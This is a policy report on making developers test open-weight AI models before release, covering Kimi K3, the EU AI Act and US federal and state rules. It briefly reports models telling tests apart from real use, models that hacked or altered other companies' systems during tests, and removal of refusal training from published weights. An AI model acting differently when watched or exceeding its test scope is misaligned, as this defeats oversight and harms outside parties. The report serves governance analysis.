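# Enforcing pre-release testing on foreign, anonymous and leaked open-weight models

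## What a testing mandate asks for and why published weights are hard to reach

A testing mandate is a legal duty to evaluate an AI model for dangerous capabilities before its release or deployment. Governments worry most about models that could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. A mandate works much better for models that a company keeps on its own servers and sells access to than for published ones. Once a developer puts a model online as a file, strangers can copy, alter and run it without asking anyone, and an authority that wanted it tested first has to find someone to hold responsible. This is hardest when the developer works abroad, the uploader used a false name, or the file was leaked.

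### Weights, derivatives and quantized copies

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so customers use them by sending requests to the companies' servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily fully open source.

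Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It offered access from the first day and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to the announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and still trails the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The announcement includes scores for coding, office work and vision, but none for dangerous capabilities. Moonshot also ran a countdown on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts other people's models for download). With seven hours to go, 1,821 users were waiting.

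Moonshot published K3's weights on the promised day. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that the files totalled 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot had published the weights of a successor of the same size by 5 November.

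Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them, for example by training the model further or merging it with another. The result is called a derivative. Most derivatives are harmless adaptations to a language or a trade, but the same methods can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

A quantized copy holds the same weights at lower numerical precision, so it usually needs less memory. At 16 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 1.4. Moonshot had stored most of K3 at 4 bits from the start, so the version the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) published on 14 August saves no space. NVIDIA converted the weights to a 4-bit format for its own chips and reduced the precision of some other weights. Scores fell from 93.2 to 92.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 80.3 to 80.2 on a test of command-line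 work. NVIDIA's version is legally a separate file from a different publisher in a different country, but it has practically the same abilities.

Publication also takes away most of the tools a developer uses to control misuse. A company that serves a closed model can monitor requests, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that a developer permanently loses these options on release, and that people with the weights can often easily undo refusal training. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for foreign access to its two newest models, and most of the world could not use them for three weeks, according to the National Law Review. A similar letter to Moonshot after 27 July could not have cut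 off access to K3, because its weights were already public.

Testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models because developers can do less about a bad result afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A developer about to publish weights has fewer remedies, because it can retrain the model or withhold the weights but cannot install filters on servers that other people run.

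### The four things a mandate needs

For a mandate to work, four things have to be in place:

1. A person or company that owes the test, and that an authority can find.
2. A moment before which the test is due, such as the first release or the first sale.
3. A tester with access to the model, whether the developer's own staff, an outside firm or a government body.
4. A sanction that hurts. The fine, multiplied by the chance of collecting it, has to exceed the cost of the test and of the delay.

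An American company with a closed model supplies all four. It has an address and a launch date, it can give testers access to the model, and it has revenue that a court can reach.

When the developer is foreign, the sanction is usually the part of a testing mandate that fails. Everybody knew that Moonshot owned Kimi K3 and when it would publish the weights. Testers also had some access, because the model was available as an online service for eleven days before publication. That was long enough for a first government assessment of its hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But if a law in Brussels or Washington had required a full test, Moonshot could have ignored it with little risk of paying a fine. A fine of any size deters little if there is almost no chance of collecting it, and a company in Beijing may have few assets abroad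 to seize. Regulators would still have some leverage, because Moonshot sells access to its models and would lose customers if it were excluded from a large market. They would not have that leverage over a laboratory that gave its weights away and sold nothing abroad.

If someone using an invented name takes K3, trains away its refusals and uploads the result, the upload has a date and any tester can open the file, but an authority has nobody to send an order to. The hub can close the account, but the uploader loses only the invented name. The upload also would not stand out among the more than 6,000 repositories (project folders for models, datasets or applications) that Hugging Face gained per day, on average, in the first ten months of 2026. The total was about two million, according to figures in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's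 autumn review.

A leak can put a model into circulation before its developer is required to test it. In March 2023, copies of Meta's LLaMA spread beyond the researchers who had permission to use it. Meta was a known American company that could easily pay a fine, but a rule that requires testing before publication never applies if the developer does not publish. Lawmakers can partly fix this by setting the deadline earlier, at the end of training or at first use inside the company. A leaked model would then at least have been tested, but the rule would still not apply to whoever spread it.

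Publishing a model's weights interferes least with testers' access, since anyone with the hardware can examine them. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous capability even when all four conditions hold.

### How much of the open-weight world is Chinese

For American and European regulators, foreign developers are the ordinary case. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, more than American models, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, published by a Chinese financial news site. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, is the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivatives on the hub, according to the National Law Review. The total number of Qwen derivatives is less clear. Hugging Face's autumn figure is above 170,000, while Alibaba claimed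 more than 300,000 in August, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two are presumably counting different things.

An uploader's nationality is a poor guide to where the weights came from. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which covers the hub's summer report. In South Korea, the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published between January and August and traced 49.3 percent of them to Chinese bases, up from 1.2 percent in 2023, according to a study cited by the Global Times. A mandate that binds domestic publishers would therefore cover many adaptations of Chinese models but not the laboratories that trained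 the originals.

Download counts should be interpreted carefully because small models dominate them. Among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in the summer report, and those above 100 billion account for just 1 percent. Few regulators would want a weapons test for the small ones. Use may be a better measure than downloads. In the week of 19 to 25 October, Chinese models handled 93.5 trillion of the 188 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that passed through OpenRouter, against 22.5 trillion for American models, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. The OpenRouter figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Google, so they describe a price-conscious part of the market.

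The summer report also shows that 1.5 percent of model repositories, about 44,000 of nearly three million, drew 99.2 percent of downloads. That concentration helps the regulator, and only a small part of those 44,000 are large enough to be dangerous.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Untested releases matter because open models are only months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capabilities. The lag is somewhat longer for cyber skills. AISI measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, in April and placed it about eight months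 behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that outside companies sometimes serve open models badly, which lowers the models' scores on private tests and could make the gap look larger than it is.

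Whichever figure is right, the lag makes mandates indirectly useful, because a government that tests the closed models of companies within its reach gets an early look at what downloadable models may do some months later. AISI describes the interval as preparation time for cyber defenders. It also cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Open models can already do damage. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

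### From the developer to the user

Several parties stand between Moonshot and a person who uses K3. The developer makes a file, and a host stores it. Other people then make derivatives, quantized versions, and mirrors, which are duplicates in a second location that stay up if the first disappears. Someone supplies the hardware. Users often reach the model through an inference provider, a company that runs it and sells its outputs. Any of these parties could be a chokepoint, an intermediary that many users depend on and that a government can order to refuse service. For K3, the candidates include Hugging Face, NVIDIA as publisher of the converted copy, and the providers on OpenRouter.

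People disagree about how much such orders could achieve. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that weights "cannot be embargoed like equipment or ripped out like radios" because the vendor gives up control when the file ships and the buyer can keep it forever. She adds that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful in the United States, and that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through the government's own purchasing. On this view, a mandate binds only the developers who would have tested anyway.

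The opposing argument is that regulators can reach a large model through the companies that host it. K3 is far too large for an ordinary computer. NVIDIA validated its copy on eight of its B300 data-centre chips, and Moonshot recommends systems with 64 or more accelerators. In *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, Digital Trends therefore expected cloud providers and larger companies to offer the model first. Such firms are easier to identify and sue than anonymous users. Moonshot itself relies on being able to hold them to its terms. Its licence requires any company that sells access to models, and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. In September, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese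 models.

The two sides are partly talking about different users. Orders to hosts and clouds could cover most ordinary use of K3 and still miss a criminal group with its own servers, which is the kind of user that dangerous-capability tests are meant to guard against. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, by the second half of 2027 a smaller model will do on a desktop computer what K3 can do today only in a data centre, without a cloud provider being involved.

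## How the EU AI Act binds developers outside Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to a company in Beijing on the same terms as one in Paris once its model is available in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, but they do not need anyone's permission to release them. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The Act's terms cover Kimi K3 well, but the Commission's ability to make its developer, Moonshot, comply is much less certain.

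### Whom the Act covers

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 2, they apply wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

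A developer that uploads a model to somebody else's website remains the model's provider. K3's provider is therefore Moonshot, not Hugging Face, though Hugging Face may have obligations under other laws.

### When a free download counts

Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions direct downloads as one way to do this. The Commission's examples include the first upload of a model to a public hub.

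The condition that the activity be commercial is more open to dispute. A university group that sells nothing could claim that its model falls outside the Act. The Commission seems sympathetic, because it disregarded research models from academic and non-profit groups when it set the size at which a model counts as general-purpose. Moonshot could hardly claim this, since it sells access to K3.

The word "first" also affects when testing is due. Moonshot offered K3 as an online service before it published the weights. If Europeans could use the service, Moonshot placed K3 on the market the day the service opened, and the download was a second way of supplying the same model. In that case, any pre-release test had to come before the online launch.

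The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model. If K3.1 Pro, the successor that Moonshot published by November, came from the same run as K3, Moonshot would only have to keep its existing risk assessment up to date. If it came from a new run, Moonshot would have to repeat every step.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The duty to test for dangerous capabilities applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

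Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Developers reserve computing power before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main run begins. The Commission could therefore learn of a model well before release.

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation of the training compute C:

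C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 reflects about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. The guidelines give the formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many very large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those P should count only the active parameters.

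The result for K3 depends on the fraction of its parameters used per token. If all 2.8 trillion were active, about 0.6 trillion training tokens would be enough to reach the 10^25 threshold. The largest training set among the guidelines' worked examples has 36 trillion tokens. With that much data, K3 would reach the threshold if it used about 46 billion parameters per token, or 1.7 percent of the total. With half as much data, it would need about 93 billion, or 3.3 percent. K3 could therefore be below the threshold only if it uses a very small share of its parameters per token or was trained on comparatively little text.

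Both possibilities are plausible, and settling the question requires Moonshot's figures for active parameters and training tokens. A provider must include its own estimate in its notification and explain the method. The estimate must also cover later fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that the provider keeps private, which would raise K3's total.

Moonshot could also accept that K3 crossed the threshold but argue that it does not belong in the class. The company has already conceded that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Developers of other open models could make the same argument about most of their releases.

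In K3's case, the Commission could reasonably point to a blind coding leaderboard on which, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, developers ranked the model above both of those rivals. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It also cannot escape the class by pointing to its safeguards. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider for failing to notify.

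### A duty to test, without a licence to release

Article 55 sets out what a provider of a systemic-risk model must do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
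- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Under the Act, an AI developer notifies the Commission, runs its own tests and decides for itself whether to release a model. It does not need state approval, unlike a pharmaceutical company, which has to wait for a regulator's authorisation before selling a new drug. The Commission can object after release, but if the weights are public, other people will already have copies.

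The timing of the tests is looser than under a strict testing mandate. The Commission wants providers to assess risks continuously from the start of the main training run, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Publishing the weights is surely such a decision, but the Commission's guidelines don't specify a number of days between testing and release.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. It was published in July 2025, and providers can voluntarily follow it to demonstrate compliance. Before placing a systemic-risk model on the market, a signatory is supposed to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a report on the model and its safety measures. The AI Office does not have to approve the report.

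Signatories of the Code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more questions and more requests for access to its models. This gives companies that intend to cooperate a good reason to sign, but a company that plans to ignore the Commission loses little by not signing.

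### The representative in Europe

A foreign provider may have no office in the EU, so Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the EU's data-protection and platform laws use the same requirement.

According to the commentary *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation. It also keeps copies for ten years and helps the authorities with investigations. If the representative suspects that the provider no longer complies with the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warns the AI Office but also leaves it without a European contact for the provider, probably when it most needs one.

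A representative gives the Commission a point of contact, which is useful with a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. But the Commission can seize little through the representative, because the fines for breaking the rules on models apply to the provider.

### What open-source developers do not have to do

The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

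All three exemptions end when a model has systemic risk. They exist because open-source models help research and are already fairly transparent, since anyone can inspect the weights, the architecture and the instructions for use. But somebody has to test a model, not just download it, to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon. The duty to evaluate has no open-source exemption.

The exemptions are also narrower than the everyday meaning of "open source" suggests. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence, including research-only clauses, limits on the number of users and requirements to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

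K3's licence probably fails this test, because larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot. So even if K3 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, Moonshot would probably still have to provide the documentation and appoint a representative.

The exemptions leave one gap in enforcement. A foreign laboratory with a smaller model and a genuinely free licence does not need a European representative. If the Commission later decides the model is dangerous enough to designate, it may have nobody in Europe to contact.

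### When the developer excludes Europe

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that keeps its model out of the EU to avoid the Act may still be bound by it. If the developer supplies the model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product placed on the EU market, the Commission considers the model placed on that market too. The original developer is normally still the provider, even if it never dealt with a European customer.

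This changes if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" and the exclusion also covers using the model in products meant for Europe. The company that brings such a product to the EU then becomes the provider of the model too.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's licence forbids any use in the EU, but a company in Singapore builds the model into a chatbot and sells it in Germany. The Singaporean company would have to evaluate the model if it has systemic risk. It could run the tests because it has the weights, but it would have more trouble estimating the training compute or summarising the training data, since it did not train the model. A cautious company would probably choose another model, in which case the rule would keep an untested model out of at least one product.

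The rule covers companies that build products, so it misses some of the ways weights spread. A European who downloads the excluded model for private use places nothing on the market. The guidelines also do not specify who the provider is if someone merely copies the files to a European website. Modifying the model first rarely changes this, because the Commission generally treats a modifier as a new provider only if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute.

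### Information requests, recalls and fines

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's powers over providers escalate in three stages, starting with the power to demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require the provider to grant access.

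The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission may request from providers at the last stage, including bringing a model into compliance, reducing a serious risk found in an evaluation, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter.

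Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores an information request or obstructs an evaluation, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

Open weights strengthen some of these powers and weaken others. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some closed models in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos. They can download K3 without permission. But a recall of K3 would achieve far less than it would for a closed model, because it would not reach copies that people had already saved.

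Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Moonshot published K3's weights six days before that, on 27 July, so the Commission had no formal power to intervene while the weights were still private. The timing does not protect Moonshot now, because the Commission can act against any provider that was still not complying on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

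### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models hacked other companies during tests.

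The requests came in two sets, according to the analysis on Mondaq. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the recipients included Chinese firms. The Commission did not name them, so it is unclear whether Moonshot received a request. It is also unclear whether any Chinese developer had to answer questions about safety, because Arab 48 says the review covered safety and security measures at more than 30 companies, while Mondaq says the group of that size was asked about copyright. A Chinese laboratory may have had to explain its training data but not whether it tested its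 models for weapons or hacking risks.

The requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave this explanation in an interview summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). By October the press had identified two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen warned that competition could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

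As of 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. If that count is right, most recipients answered, presumably including at least some of the Chinese firms. That is mildly encouraging for the Commission, although answering a letter is much easier than postponing a release.

The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar number for all AI safety staff in the office.

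Formal cases are likely to be slow. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but fined none of them in the first year. By contrast, other companies were selling access to K3 almost as soon as its weights appeared.

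### If the developer does not answer

Suppose Moonshot had no assets in the EU, appointed no representative and did not answer the Commission's letters. The Commission could still designate K3 as a systemic-risk model, download the weights, test them and publish a warning. It could also impose a fine. To collect it, the Commission would have to find money within reach of European courts, such as payments that European customers owe Moonshot, or rely on help from China.

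Losing European customers would probably matter more to Moonshot than the fine, and the Act increases that risk. Companies that build products on K3 are entitled to documentation from its provider and can complain to the AI Office if they do not get it. A bank or hospital might well avoid a model whose developer is openly defying the regulator.

The guidelines may leave the Commission with nobody to hold responsible when a foreign developer supplies a model to Europe and does not reply to the Commission. If Moonshot ignores the Commission, it remains K3's provider, and a company selling a product built on K3 does not take over Moonshot's duties for the model. If Moonshot had clearly excluded the EU, a company that built K3 into a product for Europeans would become the model's provider and would have to test it.

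The Commission has said it will revise its guidelines in light of experience, and it could try to close this gap by making a company that sells a product in Europe responsible if the developer cannot be reached. But the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and a company that only downloaded K3 did neither. The Court of Justice might decide that only a change in the law could make that company responsible.

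## What United States law and pending bills require of foreign and open models

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to test AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. The federal government runs a voluntary programme that reportedly excludes open models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these rely mostly on disclosure. Several proposals in Congress go further, and the most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, covers foreign developers and published weights. It would probably not cover Kimi K3, however, because the bill's compute threshold is ten times the EU's.

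### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

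The order does not require anyone to take part. It says nothing in its section on model releases authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Its tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

Companies have some reasons to cooperate anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect no penalties for not taking part, but warn that a company may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Neither consequence is much of a threat to Moonshot, which is unlikely to get American government contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that giving a model to an American intelligence agency may raise national security concerns in a foreign developer's own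 country.

In August the White House completed the framework the order called for, but does not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for review, and the document states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. That wording would still allow a review before release, but Axios reports that the administration left open models out of the framework altogether.

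The reported reason for leaving out Chinese models is that the framework depends on companies that want the government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This does not explain why the framework also leaves out American open models, whose developers could easily cooperate. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were responding to officials' hints about export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to worry more about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.

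MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, objects that publishing a model does not make it safer. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt it from the review under the framework as reported. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that exempting open-weight models could also give Chinese open-source companies an advantage.

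Testing an open model before release can be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards, because a test can measure what the model can do without its refusals while the developer can still withhold the weights. MacCarthy gives a different answer to the usual objection that removable safeguards make testing pointless, arguing that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. This argument is weaker and only partly works, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close accounts.

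### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

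SB 53 therefore requires testing only indirectly. It does not prescribe a particular test or a required result, but if a large developer's framework promises a biological-weapons test before each release, skipping the test would break the law. A smaller developer above the compute threshold mostly has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

A Chinese developer can fall under these rules. SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, and its definition of deployment covers publishing weights, because it includes making a model available for copying or modification. California would still need a court with jurisdiction over the developer. It would have a stronger case for jurisdiction over a company that sells access to Californians than over one whose free files they download.

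New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to match California's law closely, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it could cover a Chinese model that New Yorkers use. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Both states require developers to report certain safety incidents, including some thefts of weights.

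Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 by early June 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as the state's response to similar laws in California and New York. The main difference is that only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Because the laws are so similar, a Chinese developer could probably fall under SB 315 too.

An audit is harder to impose on an uncooperative foreign developer than a test is. Testers can download Moonshot's K3, but an auditor checking whether the company followed its own safety procedures needs access to its records and staff.

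### Why K3 probably falls below the American threshold

The American threshold of 10^26 operations could exclude Chinese models that the European threshold covers. By the formula used for the EU threshold, with 36 trillion training tokens, K3 would have to use about 460 billion parameters per token, or 17 percent of its total, to reach 10^26 operations. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used about 3 percent. At that share, K3's main training run would take roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but only a fifth of the American one. Later fine-tuning also counts, but it would have to raise the total fivefold to reach the American threshold.

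If this estimate is roughly right, the California and New York laws do not cover K3, wherever Moonshot is based. Moonshot would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue before the main duties applied. Alibaba easily exceeds that amount, so whether those duties apply to its Qwen models depends mainly on how much compute it used to train them.

A compute threshold favours developers that train efficiently, as American chip restrictions have forced Chinese laboratories to do. In the EU, the Commission can partly correct for this by designating smaller models.

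### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The six sponsors had put forward an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. That draft's main duties largely mirrored those in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into three tiers, based on their finances over the previous 36 months:

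| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed evaluator to assess its risk controls |

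Like SB 53, the bill requires testing mainly through the developer's own framework. A large developer must assess whether each of its models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and review the result when deciding whether to release the model. A developer in the lowest tier does not need a framework, so its report could contain no dangerous-capability tests. A developer stays in that tier if it earns $50 million or less over the three years, even if it spends billions on training. A state-funded developer that gives its models away could fit that description.

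The bill's definition of a developer includes any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese company with American customers would almost certainly be covered. A laboratory that only uploads free files is less clearly covered, but a court might still find that it operates in foreign commerce.

Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition covers making a model available for modification or copying. The bill also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. If K3 were above the threshold, Moonshot would have owed one report when it opened its online service and probably another when it published the weights. This approach suits open models better than the European rule, which focuses on the first time a developer makes a model available.

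The Commerce Department could not extend the law to K3, because the bill allows the new under secretary for AI security to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. Congress would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

### Emergency orders and who has to obey them

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary can first issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing and later go to court in Washington.

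An order against an open model would automatically extend to its derivatives. The text filed in the House mentions fine-tuned, quantized and merged versions, as well as later models trained largely on the original's outputs. If K3 met the compute threshold, an order against it would also cover NVIDIA's 4-bit copy.

It is less clear whether NVIDIA would have to obey. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. American courts use similar wording in injunctions, and it generally does not reach people who act independently. Hugging Face might be acting in concert with Moonshot if it kept hosting Moonshot's own page. A cloud company that had saved the weights months earlier could argue that it was acting alone, so the order might not bind everyone who runs K3, even if it applies to every version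 of the model.

The penalties are severe on paper. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Ordinary violations of the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that ignored a single reporting duty for a year could owe $365 million.

A laboratory with no American presence could still ignore most of this, since American fines would be as hard to collect as the EU's. An emergency order also takes effect only once the government serves it on the developer, which may be slow in China without the Chinese authorities' help. The threat of prison might deter executives who travel to the United States or to countries that would extradite them.

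The bill requires a large developer to register, list any American offices and name three contacts. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day. The developer does not need an office in the United States, and unlike EU law, the bill does not require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative.

The bill could limit federal action on Chinese models. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer's model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. They could not instead use an export-control letter based on the same danger. They could still act for other reasons, such as alleged theft of intellectual property.

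### Bills that would let the government stop a release

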